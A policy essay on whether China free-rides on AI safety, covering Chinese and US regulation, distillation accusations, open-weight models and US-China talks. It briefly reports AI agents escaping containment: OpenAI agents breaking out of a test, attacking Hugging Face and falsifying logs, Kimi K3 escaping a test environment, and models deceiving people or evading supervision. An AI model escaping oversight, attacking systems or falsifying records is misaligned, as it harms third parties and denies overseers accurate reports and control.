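Chinese commentators disputed that China owed any contribution in the first place. According to Xinhua's *Leading newspaper denies China's exploitation of Iraq* (2014), the People's Daily answered that American governments had made a string of mistakes in Iraq. If the United States had caused the disorder, China had no duty to help clear it up. The Diplomat's *China Is No International Security Free Rider* (2014) argued that China's less militarist approach was good for international security. Later that month,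 on a visit to Mongolia, Xi Jinping invited China's neighbours to take a free ride on China's growth.

### When a rising state pays

China's record varies by issue. Kastner, Pearson and Rector attribute this to how well China would do without an international arrangement and whether the arrangement could survive without China. If China would do badly without the arrangement, China invests in it. If China would do well without it and other countries can manage alone, China free-rides. If China would do well without it but the others need China's support, China threatens to withhold that support until they make concessions, which is known as *hold-up*.

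Kastner and his co-authors later applied this to several issues in a 2020 book. In the climate negotiations, they describe China as moving from hold-up to investment. In global finance, it went from accepting the existing arrangements to hold-up, which fits its long wait for more votes at the IMF.

Critics have a stronger case on trade and security. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Can China Become a Defender of Free Trade?* describes the common complaint that China grew rich on open trade but has been reluctant to address the harm its policies do to others. The Diplomat's *What China Wants With Global Governance* (2025) finds China's security record mixed, since it contributes money and troops to UN peacekeeping but shows little leadership on key resolutions.

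Chinese companies build strong AI models of their own, so China's outside option is fairly good. By the reasoning of Kastner and colleagues, China should be tempted to free-ride on safety research, which can continue without it. Restraint at the frontier cannot last long if China stays out, so China should be tempted to bargain over it.

There is some sign that China is bargaining. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* adds that the newspaper likened the proposal to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. The complaint about exclusion is fair, but it also reminds the other parties that they need China.

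### What China contributes

China has more binding national rules for AI than the United States. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes measures from 2023 that require any model offered to the Chinese public to reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch. Under the technical standard TC260-003, developers must check 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 200 of them (5 per cent) contain "illegal and negative" information. Other standards require labels on AI-generated text, images and video.

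Much of this does not benefit people outside China. Wong and Fedasiuk, who want the United States to compete harder over AI rules, think Chinese regulators have so far treated safety mainly as the security of the regime. A filter that stops a model from discussing the Tiananmen Square crackdown does not contribute to a global public good. Still, a regulator that can hold back a model for political reasons could also use that power on a dangerous one.

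Recent Chinese policy deals more directly with dangers that other countries share. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance published in September 2025, mixes technical risks with threats to "ideological safety". In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world.

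China is weaker at checking whether developers comply. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself. Some of its members do test models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). They test for risks ranging from harm to China's national image to helping someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the work is sometimes unclear. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* also describes BAAI as closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose joint statements call for international cooperation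 to reduce AI risks.

In their autumn 2026 essay *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin describe a split between authority and expertise. The Cyberspace Administration of China and several ministries share the power to regulate, but some of these bodies lack technical skill. Many of the best-qualified testers work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's leading model or its internal records. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that this kind of fragmentation can stop governments from cooperating even when their leaders want to.

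The government seems aware of the problem. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a national safety benchmark to address concerns including data leaks and false answers. Lee and Hedlin add that officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

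The developer Z.ai has worked with Concordia AI on a scheme that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Z.ai can publish a green model in full. It must release a yellow model in stages or keep it on its own computers while testers examine it, and it must hold a red model for review. The scheme is new, and its value depends on whether Z.ai ever puts a profitable model in the red zone.

### What the United States contributes

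Most of the American contribution comes from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will add if they find them. The companies write these frameworks themselves, though, and can change them. They also publish evidence of problems with their own products. Singer and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people, pretended to share human values or got round the systems meant to supervise them. Any developer in the world can learn from these reports for free.

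Some American states have turned part of this into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law.

No federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin. Two bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting them and does not require signatories to tell a regulator. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report incidents, but it cannot make companies use them.

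Federal spending on AI testing is small too. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI, which they call by its newer name, CAISSI, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. The comparison is rough because an agency's budget can leave out staff and computers borrowed from other parts of government, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, had already complained in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* that American funding for safety did not match American investment in AI.

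### The distillation dispute

The charge of free-riding concerns what a country takes as well as what it contributes. Chinese and Western developers can use each other's published safety methods, but this kind of free-riding does little harm.

American officials object much more strongly to distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Lawfare mentions a case in which someone sent 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. The White House took up the complaint in an April memo, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*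 (2026).

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusations by company. The last column gives Anthropic's counts from February.

| Company | What the US agencies allege | Exchanges with Claude counted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | Over 150,000 |
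| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 | Not in the February report |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in 2025 and 2026 | Not in the February report |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Not in the February report |

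DeepSeek, the best known of the six, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company learned from them. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, but nobody has shown how good the models would be without it.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that the government could have been aware of the campaigns without directing them. If the allegation is true, the government tolerated the copying, which is a weaker charge than organising it.

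Beijing denies the accusation. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. The Commerce Ministry argued that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique and that American companies have extensively distilled Chinese models. In the statement reported in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power and data. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

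The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. The difference is that Chinese companies let others build on their open-weight models, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and forbids the kind of distillation it complains of. The ministry considers such geographic restrictions unfair in themselves, so proof that the copying took place would not settle the dispute.

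If every accusation is true, the companies took Claude's capabilities without permission, but that does not show that China free-rides on safety. Those capabilities are a club good, which Anthropic sells to some customers and refuses to others. Taking them would still affect safety by narrowing the American lead, leaving American companies less time to slow down without being overtaken. It may also produce dangerous models. Anthropic thinks that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible, but it offered no test results and competes with the companies it accuses. A Chinese developer could add its own safeguards, and only tests of the finished models can show whether it has.

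### Open weights as a contribution and a risk

China's most visible contribution to other countries is its open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained trust and users around the world. The models are just as useful to the people who download them even though the companies had a commercial motive for releasing them.

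Chinese open-weight models have already helped an American company in an emergency. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because the more tightly restricted American models proved less useful for the work. A defender can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on private computers.

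Users, including attackers, can strip the safeguards from a published model and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. According to The Standard, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a closed test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August. A closed model can escape too, as OpenAI's agents did, but its owner can then switch it off.

Whether a release adds to safety therefore depends on what the model can do. A weak model gives attackers little they don't already have, and it gives defenders and researchers a tool to study. Releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon could easily do more harm than good. Z.ai's three zones follow this logic. The hard part is recognising a red model before publishing it, which takes the testing capacity that Lee and Hedlin find lacking in China.

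Beijing may also become less generous with its AI. In September the Commerce Ministry praised China's open models as available to companies everywhere. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to China's export control list. Exports of 14 would be banned outright, and the other 26 would need a licence. Exporters had to register affected deals immediately. ChinaTalk notes that what counts as an export is less clear for an AI model than for a physical good, so the effect on open-weight releases is uncertain. Tighter control could keep a dangerous model from spreading, but it would also show that other countries cannot count on access to Chinese models, despite what Chinese officials say about sharing.

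### How the verdict depends on the standard

Calling China a free-rider requires a figure for its fair share. Suppose the United States and China agreed to divide the cost of a joint testing programme. The table compares four ways to divide it. It uses approximate figures for population and for output at market exchange rates, and an estimate that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power.

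| Basis for dividing the cost | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 6% | 94% |
| Ability of the best models | About half | About half |
| Economic output | About 40% | About 60% |
| Population | About 80% | About 20% |

If China paid 30 per cent of the cost, it would pay five times its share by computing power but well under half its share by population. The first two rows both measure capability, and they differ so much because China is much further behind in hardware than in models.

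The last two rows roughly measure how much a country benefits from AI safety, since a disaster would destroy wealth and kill people. By this standard China owes a good deal, because it has much to lose. But this is also the standard a poorer country has most reason to resist, because an equal charge per person would be a heavier burden on Chinese taxpayers, who have much lower incomes than Americans.

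The answer also depends on whether the comparison covers governments or whole countries. If it includes companies, the United States probably contributes more, because its leading laboratories publish a lot of research on how models fail and how to test them. If it covers only national governments, China has the stronger rules and the United States has the more capable testing agency, though a very small one. An American official who cites Anthropic's research as proof of American leadership is taking credit for work that the federal government neither paid for nor required.

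Neither comparison can be exact with the available evidence. The leading developers do not publish comparable figures on their safety spending, and a count of safety papers would depend on how to classify work that also makes models more capable. China divides its oversight among so many bodies that it has no single budget to compare with CAISI's. Its registry lists models that went through the process, which reveals little about how many dangerous ones regulators held back.

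The third standard is the risk each country's developers create. American companies build the most capable models, so they are usually the first to create a new danger. China's state security minister has named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as potential threats to his country's critical infrastructure, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests this fear is reasonable. Chinese companies tend to build models with the same abilities months later, but they often publish the weights, which spreads the danger more widely and makes it permanent.

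Both governments fall short of this standard. The United States lets companies with the most dangerous models decide how much to tell federal officials. China has imposed duties on its developers but has not given enough skilled people the power to check that they comply. Calling either failure free-riding is misleading, because each government is obliged to supervise its own developers whatever the other does.

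The evidence that China is free-riding is strongest in research and testing, where China has much of the United States' ability but less public work to show. The evidence is weak on restraint, because neither government has limited how powerful a model its companies may train, so the United States has made no sacrifice there for China to exploit.

### Where the United States free-rides

By the same test, the United States is also free-riding, most clearly in its dependence on British testing. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to the Stanford figures that Lee and Hedlin cite. Nearly every leading model that the British institute could examine therefore comes from abroad, and most are American. British taxpayers pay to find faults in American products, while the United States spends about a sixth as much on its own testing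 centre. The United States pays too little for testing, whether judged by its capability, the benefit to its citizens or the risk that its companies create.

In return, Britain learns early what the models can do, which helps to protect it. American companies also contribute when they let the institute examine a model before release. But this access is voluntary, so the companies can withdraw it more easily than if the law required it.

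American companies also draw on Chinese work, as Hugging Face did in July. This is free-riding only in the harmless sense, because the Chinese developers offered their models to anyone. But it is awkward for Washington to claim that benefits flow only one way when American companies use Chinese models.

The United States could close the gap in testing by matching the British budget, which would cost only about $75 million more a year.

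## Talks and rival groupings between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

The United States can spend more on testing on its own, but it needs Beijing's agreement to get warnings of Chinese accidents or limits on Chinese training runs. The two governments have discussed AI on and off since 2023, and by late November 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both promises are political, so ignoring them would not break a treaty. Over the same period, each government has gathered a group of countries around it.

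### What each meeting committed the two governments to

| Date | Step | Who took part | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including both, and the EU | To study the risks and meet again |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Both | None |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Both | A shared statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries, including the United States, and the EU, without China | Voluntary joint research and testing |
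| February 2025 | Paris statement | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States | General principles |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Both | To hold government talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Both | To hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Both | No joint text on AI |

The Bletchley summit had one lasting result, the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel included a Chinese nominee. A day after the declaration, Britain, the United States and several allies agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before release, but China took no part.

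Biden and Xi agreed later that month that their officials should talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. The understanding has no inspectors or penalties, but it may not need them, because a leader who let a machine start a nuclear war would give up his own greatest power. Each side therefore has reason to comply whatever the other does. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022. The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both militaries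 can still use AI for early warning or choosing targets.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and India endorsed general principles for open and inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there against heavy regulation and against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. In this case the leading state stayed out, although signing would have placed almost no burden on it.

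### Talks run by trade officials

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a few days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold formal talks on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Liu (2026) compared how the governments described the summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. The wording later moved a little towards China's. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described a relationship built on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, both governments added "respect" before those two words. This gave Beijing some of the standing that rising states often want, without requiring Washington to give anything up.

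Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the dialogue within their trade talks of 20 to 23 September and held a first session immediately. This was more than two years after the Geneva round, which diplomats and science officials had handled. Trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks, as the Chinese Commerce Ministry has confirmed. An analysis from Fudan University attributes this to their frequent meetings and stable channel, and predicts that they will steer the dialogue towards trade questions such as export controls.

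Because trade negotiators have things to exchange, they would be the ones to arrange any deal in which the United States offered chips in return for Chinese restraint. But a dispute over tariffs or minerals could also interrupt talks about AI accidents, which both sides would want to continue during the dispute.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House and the Chinese government each published a list of results on 26 September. The American wording below comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight points.

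| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Their status | The countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel | Agreed to establish a communication channel |
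| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | No mention |

The two accounts agree on the governments' promises, which are short, but differ over the name, "super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence". When asked about it, the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not endorse the American wording. It replied that China valued the American position and respected the wording, and that the parties could discuss the matter further, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. The name could affect how officials define an incident, since "super intelligence" might suggest only the most advanced systems, whereas "artificial intelligence" could include an ordinary chatbot.

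The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. When a reporter asked whether the new mechanism mostly reflected American thinking, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to UDN's *中美AI對話 陸外交部：應堅持發揮聯合國主渠道作用*. The Trump administration has rejected UN governance of AI since 2025. Trump said after the summit that he did not want to "integrate" American AI development with China's, and was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

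### What the incident channel still lacks

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the channel was still not working. Reuters' sources, cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), said that communication had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

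A government can warn another country about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, though California requires developers to report to the state within 15 days. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule may not cover a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory.

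Even a willing company can be slow to discover that its own agents carried out an attack. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. The company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. VOA reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the victim had been a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have had a week to wonder whether the American government was behind the attack, and for most of that time nobody in Washington could have told them who was responsible.

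The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo suggests notifying the other side when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might well fall below Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with reports of minor break-ins, while a high one would exclude the near misses from which developers learn most.

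Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Someone would have to judge the cause before it is certain, and neither country has named an office to do so. Triolo recommends dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. At present the best-known contacts are a treasury secretary and a vice premier, who cannot be expected to analyze technical evidence themselves.

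The Cold War offers a more complete model. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up permanently staffed risk reduction centres, and in 1988 they promised to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a strategic ballistic missile. Both governments knew what counted as a launch and which office would send the notice. AI incidents are harder to define and can seldom be announced in advance. Even when a line works, the other side may not answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

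Either side could also free-ride on the other's warnings. A report that an agent has escaped from a laboratory may reveal how capable the agent is, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides protect sensitive information. If one side finds that the other has hidden an incident, it can stop reporting its own. This threat works best for incidents that cross the border, which the victim is likely to notice anyway, and does little to encourage reports of accidents that stay inside a laboratory.

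### What the governments agreed in Shenzhen

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, nine days before the third summit, Bessent said he hoped it would advance the exchange of good practice between the two sides in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xinhua mentioned neither a new session of the AI dialogue nor a start date for the incident channel.

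The only text that both governments published that day was a declaration with Russia. Its four points, listed in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), cover UN reform, refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear risks, but not AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the Reagan-era statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three governments' versions differ mainly in whose name comes first, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026).

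A day later, Bessent claimed a much bigger result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement to CNBC in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first and broadest version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the other two might require only that a general approve the operation the drone is part of.

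Neither the Chinese account nor the three-power declaration contains the agreement Bessent described. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it, but Chinese officials had been using that phrase about AI in general for years. The Lima understanding on nuclear launches is better established because both governments published the same sentence. It was also easier to accept, since both armies are developing autonomous weapons and a rule on ordinary military operations would constrain them far more than one on nuclear launches. Until Beijing confirms the agreement Bessent described and the two sides define what a human has to do, it is best to treat it as his account of a conversation.

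A reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety has less support. It appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the phrase is missing from the Chinese account, the declaration and Bessent's reported remarks. BigGo Finance also wrote that the leaders had agreed to maintain their tariff truce, whereas according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the truce was still to be settled at a later meeting. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose version of Trump's public remarks. At a press conference on 20 November, he suggested that the two countries could establish safeguards together, and then added, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

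Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected tariff cuts and the truce to be the main issues left for that meeting.

The nuclear part of the declaration may be a better guide to Chinese thinking than the leaders' statements about AI. The United States wants China to join a replacement for New START, which expired in February 2026. Global Times calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China could make the same argument about compute, where it is also far behind, and the objection would weaken only as China caught up.

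### WAICO

While these talks went on, China proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists 12 Asian and 10 African signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The remaining signatory is Nicaragua, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Neither the United States nor any EU member signed.

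Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It mentions no power to inspect members, set limits for their developers or penalise anyone. China is the only founding member whose companies build models close to the frontier, so even strict rules would mostly constrain China.

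WAICO makes more sense as a way to give countries representation. Xi presented it as an answer to the countries of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Most of the signatories had no part in the network of AI safety institutes, though Kenya was a founding member of both.

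If WAICO runs training programmes or shares tests, China will probably pay for most of them. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that the United States, as NATO's largest member, bore a disproportionate share of its costs while smaller allies free-rode. The same reasoning applies to WAICO because China is so much larger than the other members in AI. China may accept this to gain influence.

### Pax Silica

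The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Britain, India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU among its other members in June 2026. At a meeting that month, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told them that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

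Ten members went further on 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen summit, by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In the declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they declare a "common understanding" that they should protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and cooperate in enforcing their rules. The declaration does not name China. According to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026), it defines sensitive technology partly by the advantage that "hostile actors" would gain from acquiring it.

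The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, which have the chip industry's most important chokepoints, did not sign the declaration. They might still cooperate with American controls, as the Dutch have for years, but the declaration does not commit them to it.

The signatories proposed five working groups, of which only the one on "security and resilience" is close to AI safety. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, and that the Emirati delegate talked with the security company CrowdStrike about protecting models. Common standards for guarding model weights would be useful. Otherwise Pax Silica is a club for producing AI and keeping it from rivals, and members don't have to test their models to belong.

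Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings". At the launch of Pax Silica, Washington had described it as a way to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use that dependence as leverage, and denied that it was meant to isolate anyone. The denial is hard to reconcile with the new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips that the United States also issued that week.

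### How Kazakhstan and others hedge

Kazakhstan joined the American grouping, Pax Silica, and the Chinese one, WAICO, within three weeks of each other. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, and the government signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* found that Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO.

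Kazakhstan's two memberships give it different benefits. Madiyev expects Pax Silica to bring investment, technology transfer and help with making semiconductors and batteries, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. In return, Kazakhstan can offer minerals and a place on the trade route across the Caspian Sea. In Shanghai it received attention, with President Tokayev standing at Xi's right for the group photograph and speaking second, ahead of Guterres. He told the audience that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. RUSI concludes that Kazakhstan needs technology from both superpowers and a say in the rules.

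Kazakhstan may not be able to keep ties to both Pax Silica and WAICO for long. Radio Azattyq's *Pax Silica или WAICO* cites reports that it was being asked to choose. Washington could understandably demand this if sensitive chips were going to Kazakhstan, because Chinese companies could try to use them there. The demand would be harder to justify as a way to keep a country out of discussions about AI safety.

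Other middle powers have kept ties with both sides without joining both groupings. India signed the San Francisco Declaration, but it also endorsed the Paris statement with China and is the second-largest shareholder in China's infrastructure bank. Singapore and Malaysia host most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Singapore is in Pax Silica and Malaysia is in WAICO. An agreement that had to cover data centres in both countries could not rely on either grouping alone.

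The United States and China also each give their partners reasons to be cautious. On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times. If he follows through, Gulf states that joined Pax Silica partly for access to American computing power would lose much of the benefit they hoped for. China's proposed export controls on AI technology could likewise disappoint WAICO members that count on Chinese models. A middle power that belongs to one group and keeps on good terms with the other is partly protected against both risks.

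### Whether two clubs are better than one

Two clubs could, in principle, reduce free-riding. In the earlier example of ten equal states, each state that makes an effort gives up 10 units and brings every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A club of four is stable, and no other state joins it. But four of the outsiders could form a second club for the same reason as the first four.

| Arrangement | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | World total |
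|---|---|---|---|
| One club of four | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| Two clubs of four | 14 | 24 | 160 |
| All ten together | 20 | – | 200 |

Both clubs are stable because a state that left would cause its own club to collapse and would get only 12, from the other club, instead of the 14 it gets by staying. Two small clubs therefore achieve most of what a universal agreement would, without the need to persuade all ten states to sign. This arrangement suits additive work, such as translating tests into more languages or training regulators, and WAICO might do such work in countries that American programmes do not reach.

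The result depends on the clubs being indifferent to each other's gains. Each club of four spends 40 and gets 48 back, a surplus of 8, while the other club also gains 48 without contributing to that spending. If a club counts each unit its rival gains as a loss to itself of even a fifth of a unit, its loss is 9.6, which exceeds the surplus, so it stops. Mild rivalry is therefore enough to undo the benefit, at least for work that helps both sides equally. American officials who think China closes the gap with the United States whenever it learns something useful would not need to be very hostile to make the same choice.

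Even friendly clubs would not be enough to secure restraint, which is a weakest-link good. Only the leaders are close to the frontier, so adding Kazakhstan or Kenya to either side changes little. A club can also make its leader less willing to compromise. For example, if Washington promised to share testing methods with Beijing, it might break the rules on sensitive technology that it has just asked nine partners to help enforce.

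Neither grouping currently does much to prevent free-riding on safety, because neither has defined what its members must contribute. Pax Silica is better able to prevent it because its members control goods that others want. They could make access to chips conditional on testing and incident reports, as Nordhaus's climate club makes access to markets conditional on a carbon price. WAICO could spread the same standards among countries that distrust Washington. If the United States and China first agreed on a common definition of an incident or a common set of tests, the two groupings could extend that agreement to about 50 countries. If they do not, the groupings are likely to write different standards, and governments will get used to defending their own.

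### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the limit of what talks can achieve. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Stafford and Trager's model gives his pessimism some theoretical support, since it predicts that a follower in this position will refuse to stop. McGuire still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

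American officials describe the talks in similar terms. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, sees this as an attempt to manage risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage. A rising state has little reason to give up anything for such an arrangement, though it may accept the parts that require no concessions.

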